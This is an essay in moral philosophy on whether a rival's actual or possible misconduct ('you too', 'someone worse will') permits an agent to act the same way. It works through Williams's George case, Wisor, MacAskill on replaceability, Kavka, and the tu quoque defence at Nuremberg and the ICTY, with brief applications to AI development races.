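# "If I Don't, Someone Worse Will": Does a Competitor's Possible Misuse Permit a Developer to Do the Same?

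## Two defences and what each must show

People criticised for a harmful act often reply that the critic does it too, or that someone less scrupulous would do it in their place. Arms exporters have argued this way, as have firms that paid bribes abroad and, more recently, advocates of building artificial intelligence (AI) as fast as possible. Logicians have mostly asked whether such replies are fallacies, while moral philosophers ask whether another person's bad conduct, or the fear of it, can ever make it permissible to act the same way.

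Suppose a shopkeeper sells cigarettes to a fifteen-year-old boy, and the owner of the shop opposite objects. The shopkeeper might reply, "You sell to children too." This is a *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too"), which answers a criticism by pointing to the critic's own similar conduct. Or the shopkeeper might reply that the boy would otherwise go to a man at the market who sells smuggled cigarettes and includes cheap vodka. This second reply is about what a third person would do. Either reply can be true while the other is false, since the owner opposite may never have sold to a child and there may be no man at the market.

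A tu quoque is poor evidence about whether the criticism is correct. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, discusses a father who smokes and tells his son not to. The son retorts that his father has no right to lecture him. This doesn't refute the advice, because smoking is just as unhealthy whatever the father does. It is more effective as a challenge to the father's authority, since a man who regularly ignores his own advice may not believe it. Aikin also allows that hypocrisy can be a sign that nobody could follow the advice in practice. The shopkeeper could argue this if every shop on the street had given up checking ages, but that would still fall far short of showing that it is permissible to sell cigarettes to a child.

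### "Someone worse will", premise by premise

The reply about the man at the market has a better chance of making the sale permissible, because it bears on what happens to the boy. In general form it has five premises:

1. If the agent does not act, another actor will.
2. The agent's act stops the other actor's act or takes its place.
3. The result is less bad than the other actor's would have been.
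4. The agent has no better option.
5. No moral constraint forbids the act whatever its result.

If all five are true, the agent may act.

The claim that another actor will step in is a counterfactual. It concerns what would have happened if the agent had not acted, which nobody can observe. The person who makes the claim usually gains if others believe it, and sometimes people make it true by believing it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) raises this last problem for companies that might one day build whole-brain emulations (computer simulations of human brains). If every company mistreated its emulations for fear of falling behind, together they would intensify the race they feared, whereas the race would slow if they all ignored that fear.

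Whether the agent's act displaces someone else's is easy to overlook. A chemist who takes a job in a weapons laboratory fills a post that only one person can hold, so his act is substitutive, meaning that it takes the place of another's. But the boy can buy one packet at the shop today and another at the market tomorrow. If he does, the shopkeeper's sale is additive, meaning that it comes on top of the other sale, and the shopkeeper has made things worse.

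Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let *h* be the harm that the agent's act would do and *H* the harm that the other actor's would do. Let *p* be the chance that the other actor goes ahead if the agent holds back, and *q* the chance that the agent's act would stop him. Holding back then has an expected harm of *pH*. Acting has an expected harm of *h* + *p*(1 − *q*)*H*, because the other actor may go ahead anyway. Acting is the less harmful course only if

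*h* < *pqH*.

If *p* and *q* are both one half, the other actor's version must be more than four times as harmful as the agent's own for acting to be better than doing nothing. Even then, acting may not be the best option. The shopkeeper could also turn the boy away and report the man at the market, but framing the choice as one between "me" and "him" leaves that option out.

Three different arguments go by the slogan "if I don't, someone else will":

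- **Replacement argument:** the act is permissible because someone else would otherwise do it with the same result.
- **Worse-actor argument:** the act is permissible because someone else would otherwise do it with a worse result.
- **Defensive violation:** the agent breaks a moral rule to avoid losing out to others who already break it.

The arithmetic counts against the replacement argument. If *H* equals *h*, acting can never be less harmful than not acting. At best the two are tied, and only if it is certain both that the other actor would go ahead and that the agent's act would stop him. This probably explains why people disagree about whether the argument has any force. Taliaferro (2017), answering a reader on the AskPhilosophers website, thought that if nobody can prevent an injury, a utilitarian may treat it as an open question who causes it. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do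 it somebody else will* denies that even theories which judge acts by their consequences can justify the argument. Taliaferro's answer assumes that the injury is bound to happen, but real sellers seldom know enough about their competitors to be sure of that.

*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reports an experiment on whether people use the replacement argument to excuse their own selfish actions. When a social norm classed a selfish action as immoral, subjects did not excuse it by reasoning that someone else would take it. When there was no such norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if another subject could do so in their place. So the argument seems to tempt people mainly when they already doubt that the act is wrong. The experiment could not show whether the argument is sound.

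The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983) took the idea of a defensive violation from Hobbes and developed it in *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right*. It differs from the other two because the loss that matters is the agent's own. A shopkeeper who says "every other shop sells to teenagers, and I'll go under if I don't" is not claiming that his teenage customers are any better off. Kavka thinks such violations are often permissible when vital interests are at stake, but he sets restrictions, and an important one concerns harm to innocent bystanders.

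### Outcomes, constraints and lesser evils

Whether the agent may act also depends on one's moral theory. Consequentialism is the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. On that view, if the shopkeeper is right about the man at the market and has no better option, selling is permissible and probably required.

Deontological constraints are rules against certain kinds of act, such as killing an innocent person, that hold even when breaking them would lead to a better outcome. Someone who accepts a constraint against selling addictive drugs to children can accept every claim made about the market and still tell the shopkeeper to refuse.

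A lesser-evil justification is the claim that a harmful act is permissible because it prevents a much greater harm. It appeals to people who believe in constraints but think they can be overridden when enough is at stake. In terms of the inequality above, *pqH* would have to be many times larger than *h*, so a slight improvement on the other actor would not be enough. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* supports this high standard by pointing out that people have committed many atrocities against outsiders in the name of their own group's interests. That history is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who claims the justification, though it doesn't show that the claim is always false.

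### Permission, excuse and standing to blame

Suppose the shopkeeper says to the owner opposite, "They all do it, and so do you." The shopkeeper could be claiming permission, arguing that the sale was not wrong, all things considered, because everyone was selling. The shopkeeper could instead be offering an excuse, admitting that the sale was wrong but arguing that a shopkeeper under that much pressure deserves less blame, or none. Or the shopkeeper might be challenging the owner's standing to blame (the owner's entitlement to complain), which leaves open whether the sale was wrong.

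*When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (1991) distinguishes permission from excuse by how people respond to an act. They regard an excusable act as impermissible but are prepared to withhold the blame it deserves, because of something like ignorance or incapacity. A justified act deserves no blame. *Excuse, justification and collapse* tests this distinction with a witness who commits perjury because a mobster has threatened to slash his face. On the usual view, he did wrong but has an excuse, because many people in his position would have done no better. Yet one could describe the act more narrowly, as lying under a credible threat that most people could not resist, and call that permissible. The paper concludes that there seems little prospect of ruling out this move in morality without first taking a stand on what makes acts wrong.

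The distinction still matters in practice. Lawyers often hold that a third party may help with a justified act but not with one that is merely excusable. If that carries over to morality, a shop assistant told to ring up the sale should want to know whether her employer is claiming a justification or an excuse. His fear of bankruptcy may deserve some sympathy without giving her any reason to help.

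Standing depends on who is criticising. The entry on blame in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes G. A. Cohen, who observed that someone who asks "Where do you get off criticizing me for that?" neither denies nor affirms that the criticism is sound. She denies the critic's right to make it. Upadhyaya (2023), in *The Good and the Wrong of Hypocritical Blaming*, considers the case in which the blame is accurate but the blamer is guilty of similar wrongdoing. An attack on standing therefore works against only one critic at a time. The owner opposite may have to keep quiet, but the boy's mother, who has never sold cigarettes, can make the same complaint.

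Kavka makes all three claims. His claim about standing is that people who break a rule for advantage have no right to complain when their victims break it against them. He also makes the stronger claim that some of those responses are permissible. Finally, he says that when a defensive violator has a great deal at stake but the harm to others narrowly outweighs what he has at stake, he acts impermissibly but may still deserve an excuse.

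### From actual to merely possible misconduct

The other actor's conduct may be actual, announced, probable or merely possible. The man at the market may have sold to children this week in front of witnesses. He may only have announced that he intends to. He may have announced nothing but have a record of such sales and a van full of stock, which makes it probable that he will. Or he may simply have a stall and nothing physically preventing him. *Tu Quoque?* (2002) notes that people cite past, present, future and intended conduct alike when they answer a critic, so the slide from one to another is easy to miss.

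Merely possible misconduct gives a tu quoque almost no support. In *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance*, Anderson, Aikin and colleagues (2011) imagine a general on trial for firebombing areas full of civilians. She admits that she broke the rules of war but insists that the enemy's army would have done the same in her position. Even if she is right, the enemy's civilians did nothing to deserve the bombing. What people would probably do under pressure can also differ from what they endorse, so her prediction does not show that the enemy has given up its objection. Anderson, Aikin and colleagues do think such hypotheticals are sometimes relevant, for instance when they expose a double standard. A football fan who excuses his own team's fouls would see them differently if he supported the other side. That is a reason to distrust his judgement, but it does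 not permit the players to commit fouls.

In the worse-actor argument, a mere possibility can matter, because a small *p* multiplied by an enormous *H* may still be a large number. People insure their houses for the same reason. But anyone who argues from a possibility has more to prove than someone who can point to an actual sale. Nearly everyone could do nearly anything, so without some estimate of *p* the argument would justify almost any act, including the other actor's, since he can say the same about the agent. When nobody knows *p*, people tend to go by the size of the feared harm instead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, who recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". They warn that officials in an AI race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of the technology if falling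 behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Acting on a fear can also bring about the thing feared. Kavka imagines two rivals, each of whom hears from a usually reliable source that the other is armed and out to kill him. Both reports are false. Each man legally buys a gun, they meet in a lift, and both draw. Kavka asks what wrong either has done, and it is hard to name one. But their defence depends largely on the source's reliability, which made the danger probable as far as either man could tell. A man who bought and drew a gun because a stranger might conceivably be armed would have created the same standoff with much less justification.

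Evidence about the other actor's plans therefore matters a lot. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. If other actors, such as China, do not plan to build AGI rapidly, nobody urgently needs to race them to it.

### What counts as "similar"

Both defences compare the agent's conduct with someone else's, and a careless comparison can make either defence look stronger than it is. In Aikin's example, a small child protests that her father sends her to bed at half past seven but stays up much later himself. He is not applying a double standard, because adults need less sleep than small children.

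With technology, "doing something similar" may mean building the same thing or misusing it in the same way. The shopkeeper and the owner opposite both stock cigarettes legally, so only the sale to a child needs defending. Arguments about AI can have the same ambiguity. *Against racing to AGI* quotes an essay from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to which China sees AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control" and the greatest risk is that China wins global dominance in it. The fear is about how China would use AI, but it is meant to support the conclusion that the West should get ahead in building it.

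A developer who reasons like this must show that it may build and take any risks of accident or theft that come with building. If it also sold tools for population control, it would have to justify that separately, because the argument for building would not justify the sales.

The ambiguity can also inflate the estimate of *p*, because evidence that a competitor is building a system does not show that the competitor will misuse it. If there is an 80 percent chance that the competitor builds the system and a 25 percent chance that it then misuses it, the chance of misuse is 20 percent. Displacement is also harder to show, because building a system does not by itself stop others from building or misusing another. It might do so if the first to build it gained what *Against racing to AGI* calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Without that advantage,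 the paper observes, losing the race would be much less terrible, and there would be much less reason to enter it.

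## George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the worse-actor argument a famous test case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. Smart's half defends utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that ranks outcomes by how much happiness they contain, and Williams's half attacks it.

His example concerns George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work, partly because his health is poor. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does. He also knows that if George turns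 the job down, it will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster. This worry is part of why he wants George there. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

Real people who say "someone worse will" seldom have evidence as good as George's. There is one job, one known rival, and an informed witness who doesn't much like the weapons. So if it is still wrong for George to take the job, that is probably not because he is mistaken about the facts.

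### What George has to answer for

Williams says a utilitarian would tell George to accept the job, and would think the answer obvious, because the research would go more slowly and George's children would be better off. He traces this advice to a doctrine he calls negative responsibility, which holds that if I am responsible for anything, I am just as responsible for what I allow or fail to prevent as for what I do myself. The doctrine follows from caring only about which states of affairs come about. Under this doctrine, if George knows that refusing will lead to faster weapons research, he is responsible for the difference, even though another man will do the research.

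Williams tests the doctrine on a second case. Jim, a botanist, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim declines, a soldier, Pedro, will shoot all twenty. Williams accepts that, if Jim declined, the families of the dead could truthfully tell him that he could have prevented it. But he denies that Jim would have made the deaths happen, because Jim's refusal would not make Pedro shoot. If the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative", he would be lying. The same goes for George's rival, who has his own plans and would use the opening George left him.

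Williams thinks the difference between doing something and letting it happen matters a great deal but is too unclear to settle cases as hard as these. He relies instead on the difference between a person's own projects and someone else's. A project can be as ordinary as wanting food, but some projects are what he calls commitments, which a person takes so seriously that they are what his life is about. One of his examples of a cause that can play this role is the abolition of chemical and biological warfare.

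A utilitarian treats George's commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, and tells him to set it aside whenever the total would be higher without it. That total depends on what other people want. On this view, George should make weapons because his rival is keen to, but should stay away from the laboratory if the rival is lazy. Williams finds it absurd to demand that a man step aside from what his life is about because someone else's plans have changed the total. The demand cuts George off from the convictions behind his actions, and Williams calls this an attack on his integrity in the most literal sense.

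George thinks the work is wrong, and he doesn't regard his opposition to the weapons as an unpleasant feeling. Williams doesn't rest his objection on how dreadful George would feel in the job, because if accepting is right by utilitarian standards, then guilt about accepting is irrational by the same standards, and a consistent utilitarian should give it little or no weight.

Williams concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong for George but probably right for Jim. He does little to explain the difference, suggesting only that it may matter that the people Jim could save are actual people standing in front of him.

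The integrity argument is less decisive about what George may do than it first appears. It gives a good reason why nobody can demand that he take the job, but it is harder to see why he would be wrong to take it if he decided, after thinking it over, that his children came first. The argument also applies only to people who are committed to opposing such weapons. The rival could take the same job without any loss of integrity, but that hardly makes it more acceptable for him to take it. The people the weapons might kill could also fairly ask why George's convictions should count for so much. Williams himself remarks that the captives quite properly have no interest in Jim's integrity.

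### Permitted but still objectionable

In *The moral problem of worse actors* (2014), Wisor treats George's predicament as an instance of a general problem. In such cases, an agent of at least average morals is considering an act that she ought not to do, other things being equal. A less moral agent intends to do it if she doesn't, and the consequences would be much worse if he did. She can easily and reliably foresee both his intention and the difference in consequences. Only one of them can do the act at any given time.

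That last condition excludes arms sales in a war zone where every extra sale leads to more deaths, because those sales are additive. Wisor also sets aside other harms that many agents produce together, and rivals who would do the same harm or slightly less. His account therefore gives no support to the replacement argument.

One of Wisor's real examples is Talisman Oil, which around the turn of the century held a minority stake in an oil consortium in Sudan. The Sudanese government was using oil revenue to fight a civil war. Under heavy pressure from campaigners, Talisman sold its stake to an Indian oil company. According to Wisor, the buyer was less responsive to human rights groups and less likely to follow good practice on security, labour and the environment. Canada, whose government had regularly pressed Sudan over its abuses, also lost influence. This example has an advantage over George's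 because the first company actually left and we know who replaced it. But Wisor's evidence is mostly about how the buyer was likely to behave. He doesn't compare the harm done before and after the sale, so it is hard to say how much worse the replacement was.

Wisor objects to two simple ways of resolving the problem. One is absolute deontology, which holds that what other people will do is irrelevant to what George may do. Wisor imagines a case in which George's refusal would foreseeably lead to a new chemical weapon that kills hundreds of millions of people. It is hard to believe a theory that gives this outcome no weight in his decision.

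An absolute consequentialist has the opposite difficulty. Suppose a commander has orders to massacre 1,000 innocent people. If he refuses, his second-in-command will kill the same 1,000 and also break one other person's finger. The consequentialist has to say that morality requires the commander to lead the massacre to save a finger. Wisor thinks stating this view is enough to refute it. If a finger seems too trivial to count, he lets the reader substitute one additional death.

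A consequentialist could object that a real commander would have other options, such as warning the villagers or arresting his deputy. Wisor accepts that people often have more than two options, but he thinks the choice is sometimes simply whether to do the act. Talisman, for example, could leave Sudan in several ways, but it still had to either leave or stay. A determined consequentialist can also accept the conclusion about the commander. For everyone else, the two examples are good evidence that both the act and its alternative matter. They don't establish how much worse the other actor must be, and Wisor admits he can't give a threshold.

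He himself thinks the act becomes easier to permit as the gap between the two results grows, and may become obligatory if the gap is large enough, but that it remains objectionable even then. He contrasts this with self-defence, where a culpable attacker has forfeited his right not to be hit. The people George's weapons might kill have not forfeited theirs, so George owes something for what he does even if he is right to do it.

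Wisor attaches four kinds of responsibility to such acts:

- **Integrity.** For Wisor this means being faithful to all of one's serious commitments, and George's include feeding his children. George can keep his integrity if he takes the job reluctantly, but not if he collects promotions and bonuses and then moves to an even worse weapons maker. He must also refuse in at least some of the cases where the argument is available.
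- **Public condemnation.** George should say openly that he would rather not develop chemical weapons. His friends can then check whether he does what he said he would, including making slow and halting progress at work.
- **Regulation.** He should do the work in the least harmful way, which may mean deliberately undermining it. He should also support rules that would stop the worse actor, since a ban on the weapons would make his rival's zeal irrelevant.
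- **Compensation.** He might have to give part of his salary to organisations that help survivors of war. A company that pulls out for moral reasons may owe a smaller amount to the people its successor harms, because it already had a relationship with them.

These duties are a useful test of sincerity. Someone who takes a weapons job only to keep out a zealot should welcome a ban that abolishes the job, whereas someone who wants the salary has a reason to oppose it. But George would find it difficult to carry out all of them. A laboratory is unlikely to keep a chemist who publicly condemns its research and does little work, and if it dismisses him, the rival gets the post after all. George may have to keep quiet to be of any use, and then nobody outside can tell him apart from a chemist who had no objection.

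Wisor also thinks the worse actor's existence should have less weight the less likely he is to step in and the smaller the difference he would make. But Wisor thinks even a low probability can matter. He imagines the United States considering whether to stop supporting an abusive government, with a 40 percent chance that a new backer would take over and let promising peace talks collapse. He gives that possibility some weight because decades of further war might follow.

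Finally, Wisor makes an exception for acts that are *mala in se*, or wrong in themselves. He argues that no serious morality can require a decent person to commit certain kinds of act, so the presence of a worse actor can at most make them permissible. On this view, the commander has no duty to lead a massacre, though he might be allowed to lead one if the alternative were bad enough. Wisor doesn't specify which acts belong in this class, and people who invoke the argument have an obvious interest in keeping the class small.

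### Replaceability as career advice

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) starts with jobs that do good. Suppose Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity worker, and the person the charity would otherwise hire would save nine. Her taking the job saves only one more life a week. If she instead took a lucrative job and gave most of her pay to charity, it is very unlikely that anyone else would have made those donations.

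The same subtraction applies to harm. MacAskill argues that it is often ethically preferable to fund charity through a well-paid but "morally controversial" career than through a less lucrative one that nobody objects to. His examples of controversial careers include petrochemicals, some kinds of finance, and work for companies involved in the arms industry. He excludes careers he calls reprehensible, such as being a hit man or a concentration camp guard.

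One objection is that these jobs harm people. MacAskill replies that if Sophie turns down an engineering job at a petrochemical company, someone else will take it, and we have no reason to think she would cause more carbon dioxide emissions than that person. Nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people who receive her donations are better off. He compares her to Jim, who shoots a captive who would have died anyway.

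This reply doesn't work when taking the job changes who gets hurt. A trader who speculates on wheat will make different trades from her replacement and so hurt different people. Here MacAskill relies on the fact that she foresees the harm but doesn't intend it. If she does less harm than her replacement would, she resembles someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does as much harm or more, her donations must do much more good than her trading does harm. He also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, kept them inefficient on purpose, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

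George's case is harder to fit into this scheme than a wheat trader's. He doesn't want anyone to die, but chemical weapons are made to hurt people, so it would be odd to call their victims a side effect of the research. He might also develop a different weapon than his rival would, and an army might use it against different people.

MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that Williams is right about George's integrity, but he thinks that many people aren't in George's position. Some graduates have no deep commitment against the career, or haven't formed deep commitments at all. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may recoil from working for an oil company because people who do so usually harm the environment. If she could do more for the climate by taking the job and donating her salary, MacAskill thinks that integrity requires her to revise her commitment.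 He cites Friedrich Engels, who worked at a capitalist firm he hated in order to support Karl Marx. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by doing this than he would have by refusing.

MacAskill may not be able to make this reply and still concede George's case. If George opposes chemical weapons only because they kill people, he has the same sort of reason as the campaigner to take the job, and his reluctance rests on the same sort of mistake. But if his commitment is not to make such weapons himself, he has made no mistake, and telling him that fewer weapons would result doesn't answer him. Williams's argument needs this second kind of commitment. I think the real disagreement between the two philosophers is over whether people are entitled to care so much about whether they make the weapons themselves.

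MacAskill ranks careers by how much altruistic reason a person has to choose them, and he says explicitly that he isn't concerned with what anyone is obligated to do. A career could rank highly on that scale and still be impermissible, so his ranking doesn't settle whether George may accept the job.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog post *If you want to do the most good*, a reply to MacAskill, objects that replaceability alone sets no limit on what it can justify. It could justify dealing drugs or dropping a nuclear bomb, as long as someone equally qualified was willing to do the same. Meaning well is not enough either, since the drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses and schools and probably thought of himself as a hero. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposes a limit: replaceability can count in favour of jobs that cause harm indirectly, but not of jobs that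 involve inherently immoral acts, such as gross rights violations. This seems a sensible place to draw the line, but it concedes the objection, because the limit comes from a moral constraint that needs its own argument.

MacAskill's own organisation, 80,000 Hours, later became much more cautious. Its post *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think* (2015) apologises for having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view and used it as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs. The post argues that half of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm, and that most non-consequentialists think it wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do so anyway. MacAskill then co-wrote 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which advises against seriously harmful careers in the vast majority of cases, even for people who expect someone else to replace them. The article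 still treats Schindler as an exception for emergencies.

### A sum for one post

Some invented numbers show why the probability of replacement matters so much. Suppose that George would cause 60 units of harm in the job, that his rival would cause 100, and that an empty post would cause none. As before, *p* is the chance that the rival steps in if George refuses. Assume that the laboratory otherwise leaves the post empty. Since only one person can hold the post, *q*, the chance that George's accepting stops the rival, is one. Accepting is then less harmful only if

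60 < 100*p*,

which means that replacement must be more than 60 percent likely.

If the older chemist is right and *p* is 90 percent, refusing leads to 90 units of expected harm, and on this calculation alone George should accept. If *p* is 50 percent, refusing leads to only 50, and George would make matters worse by accepting, even though his rival would do more harm in the job than he would. Accepting reduces expected harm only if George would do less harm than the average of what would result from his rival taking the job and from the job staying empty, weighted by the probability of each.

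George has little evidence for estimating *p* beyond the word of a man who wants him to accept the job. 80,000 Hours notes that an employer may be unable to find anyone else at the same salary, and suggests asking what it would do in that case. George also needs the money. In a full utilitarian calculation, his salary and his children's welfare count in favour of accepting, but they also give him a motive to believe that the rival is certain to take the job if he doesn't. 80,000 Hours advises special caution when the person making the estimate stands to gain.

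The figure of 60 for George's own harm may be too low. Employers usually pick the candidate they think will do the job best, and at a weapons laboratory, doing the job better means doing more harm. George would get the job through a friend's influence, so he may be no better a chemist than his rival. But a gifted chemist with good intentions could easily do more harm than a mediocre one with none. MacAskill also concedes that people who take lucrative jobs for altruistic reasons can pick up their colleagues' values, and George might do the same. If there is a one in four chance that he becomes as zealous as the man he kept out, his expected harm rises to 70, and so does the percentage he needs.

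Williams is suspicious of appeals to effects like these because philosophers tend to make them, on thin evidence, when they want a utilitarian calculation to give the respectable answer. His warning fairly applies to the one-in-four figure, which I made up. But it would be just as arbitrary to assume that twenty years in a weapons laboratory would leave George unchanged.

The rival could also do harm elsewhere if George takes the post. Suppose that, whenever George displaces him, he finds work in another weapons laboratory and does 25 units of extra harm there. Accepting then has an expected harm of 60 + 25*p*, so George should accept only if replacement is more than 80 percent likely. If the rival would do 40 or more units of extra harm elsewhere, accepting can't be the less harmful choice, whatever the probability of replacement.

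George may also have better options than accepting or simply refusing. Williams admits that examples like his arbitrarily restrict the alternatives, and that readers might raise this objection to George's case in particular. Suppose *p* is 70 percent, so that refusing does 70 units of expected harm and accepting does 60. If George refused and then told a newspaper about the laboratory, and this had a one in five chance of getting it closed before it did any harm, the expected harm would fall to 56.

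Even an accurate sum would treat harm that George does as equivalent to harm that he fails to prevent. Someone who believes in constraints will want the benefits to exceed the harm by a large margin before George may cause it, even before considering his complicity in the laboratory's work. 80,000 Hours reports a rough impression of the philosophical literature that many people would allow serious harm to others once the benefits are about 100 times larger, and that people who lean towards consequentialism might accept 10 times. Where the harm is only a side effect, the article suggests that a ratio of between two and five might be enough. If replacement is certain, George prevents 100 units of harm by causing 60, a ratio of less than two.

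George could object that this is the wrong test, because his rival would have harmed the same people anyway. If that were true of every one of them, George would be much closer to Jim's position, and the case for accepting the job would be a good deal stronger. But the captives Jim could save understand the bargain and are begging him to take it. George doesn't know who his victims would be or whether his rival would have harmed them too, and he can't ask them.

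## Dönitz at Nuremberg and the tu quoque defence

Admiral Karl Dönitz's best-known defence at Nuremberg depended on what his accusers had done, whereas George could defend taking the laboratory job without knowing anything about his critics. Dönitz commanded Germany's submarines, or U-boats, from the start of the Second World War, took over the whole navy in January 1943 and became head of state after Hitler's death. The International Military Tribunal, whose judges came from Britain, the United States, France and the Soviet Union, tried him alongside other German leaders.

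One charge was unrestricted submarine warfare, or sinking merchant ships without warning. Germany had joined a 1936 naval protocol that barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship until its passengers and crew were safe, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. According to the judgment, which the French history website PHDN reproduces, the prosecution said Germany had ignored the protocol since 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, and had disguised this with hypocritical talk of Allied violations. Dönitz insisted that his navy had always kept within the law.

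### The questions for Admiral Nimitz

In March 1946 Dönitz's lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, asked permission to send written questions to Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet. Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT* records the argument that followed. Kranzbühler wanted to show that American submarines had attacked Japanese ships without warning and had not helped survivors when doing so would have endangered the submarine. The British prosecutor, Sir David Maxwell-Fyfe, objected that even if the United States had broken the laws of war, this had no bearing on whether Germany had.

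Kranzbühler replied that he thought the Americans had obeyed the law and that he had no wish to accuse them of breaking it. The treaty protected "merchant vessels", a term he considered ambiguous. He thought the treaty no longer covered a ship with orders to resist submarines, and that it did not apply in a war zone that a government had warned all ships to avoid. He argued that if the American navy had understood the treaty in the same way, that was evidence that the Germans had understood it correctly.

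Kranzbühler was arguing that neither navy had done anything wrong, so this isn't really a tu quoque. Francis Biddle, one of the American judges, asked how the conduct of any navy could show what a law meant. Kranzbühler answered that international law comes from the acts of governments as well as from treaties. This answer has some merit, since the world has no legislature, and he could cite the American chief prosecutor, Robert Jackson, in support. But if a rule lapsed whenever enough powerful states broke it, the laws of war would tend to lapse in wartime, when they are meant to apply.

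In his closing speech that July, also in the Harvard Law School Library transcript, Kranzbühler departed from this argument. He said that Britain had declared danger zones along the European coast and made unlimited attacks inside them. He added that the Allies' use of the atom bomb against Japanese cities proved that they too thought decisive measures were justified, even when those measures contradicted current views of international law. The remark about the bomb is a tu quoque because it points to Allied conduct without claiming that the conduct was legal.

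### What the tribunal decided

The tribunal allowed the questions, and Kranzbühler offered Nimitz's answers in evidence on 2 July 1946, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center. The judges considered different kinds of ship separately in their judgment.

Britain had put guns on its merchant ships, told their crews to report the positions of submarines, and in October 1939 announced that it had ordered them to ram U-boats if possible. Given this, the tribunal was "not prepared to hold Dönitz guilty" for his submarine warfare against British armed merchant ships, according to PHDN's text of the judgment.

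The tribunal did, however, hold that Dönitz violated the protocol by ordering U-boats to sink neutral ships without warning in zones Germany had proclaimed around Britain. It ruled this way because the governments that drew up the later treaties knew Germany and Britain had both used such zones in the First World War, and still made no exception for them.

The prosecution also accused him of ordering his crews to kill shipwrecked survivors. The judges did not find this proved, but they called his orders ambiguous and deserving of "the strongest censure". They did find that he had ordered crews not to carry out the rescues the protocol required. The defence argued that aircraft had made rescue too dangerous for submarines. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a commander who could not rescue a ship's crew had to let the ship go.

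Dönitz had therefore broken the law in two respects. But the tribunal stated, in PHDN's text, that his sentence "is not assessed on the ground of his breaches" of the law of submarine warfare. It cited "all the facts proved", two in particular. The British Admiralty had announced an order in May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and Nimitz had stated that the United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

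Dönitz still received ten years in prison. The tribunal found that he had been active in waging aggressive war. According to PHDN, the tribunal also held him responsible for leaving Hitler's Commando Order in force when he took over the navy. Under that order, German forces killed captured Allied commandos.

### Lawful, or unfair to punish?

The tribunal did not accept that Nimitz's answers showed the sinkings to be lawful, since it referred to Dönitz's breaches of the law in the same sentence in which it declined to punish them. The only sinkings it refused to condemn were those of British armed merchant ships, and it based that refusal on what Britain had done with those ships. A merchant ship that reports submarines and tries to ram them becomes more like a warship. In January 1940, however, U-boats were ordered to attack all Greek merchant ships in a zone around the British Isles, and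 what American submarines later did in the Pacific could not have made Greek sailors any more liable to attack.

Kranzbühler could answer that the tribunal had misunderstood the law, and that a treaty disregarded by the main naval powers was no longer binding. If so, the judges should have acquitted Dönitz on this charge. He separately argued, also in the Harvard Law School Library transcript, that the 1930 treaty had dropped an earlier proposal to prosecute people who violated the submarine rules. That would suggest that a breach was a matter between governments and not a crime by an admiral. This may be a good argument, but it doesn't depend on what Allied submarines did.

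The better reading is that the tribunal thought the acts unlawful but considered it unfair to punish them. The judges didn't explain why, and at least three explanations are possible:

- **Unequal treatment.** Nobody was going to try a British or American admiral for similar orders.
- **Excuse.** An officer might reasonably doubt that a rule was still binding when the largest navies ignored it.
- **Standing.** Judges appointed by Britain and the United States were badly placed to punish a man for what their own countries had done.

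These explanations would have led to different results if Greek and Swedish judges had tried Dönitz. If the problem was standing, it would largely have gone away, and they could have punished him. If he had an excuse, he would have had it in any court. If the problem was unequal treatment, they could have corrected it by also trying Allied admirals. *Defenses*, a chapter of a Leiden University doctoral thesis on the later Nuremberg trials, classes tu quoque as a "jurisdictional" defence, separate from substantive ones. That fits the standing explanation best, because it makes the plea an objection to the court rather than a denial of the crime.

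Three American naval officers who attended the trial were uncomfortable for a different reason. In the Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, they called the prosecution of military men an anomaly. Their objection would apply even if no other navy had used Dönitz's methods, so it does not support a tu quoque defence.

### Duties that do not depend on the enemy

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the UN Security Council set up to try crimes committed in the wars there, considered the defence directly in the Kupreškić case (2000). The prosecution had charged six Bosnian Croats over an attack on Bosnian Muslims in and around the village of Ahmići in April 1993. The attackers killed civilians, including children, and burned their homes. The defendants argued in part that Muslims had been making similar attacks on Croats. According to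 the tribunal's summary, the trial judges called the tu quoque defence fallacious and inapplicable. They convicted five of the six men. An appeal later cleared three of them but left the ruling on tu quoque in place.

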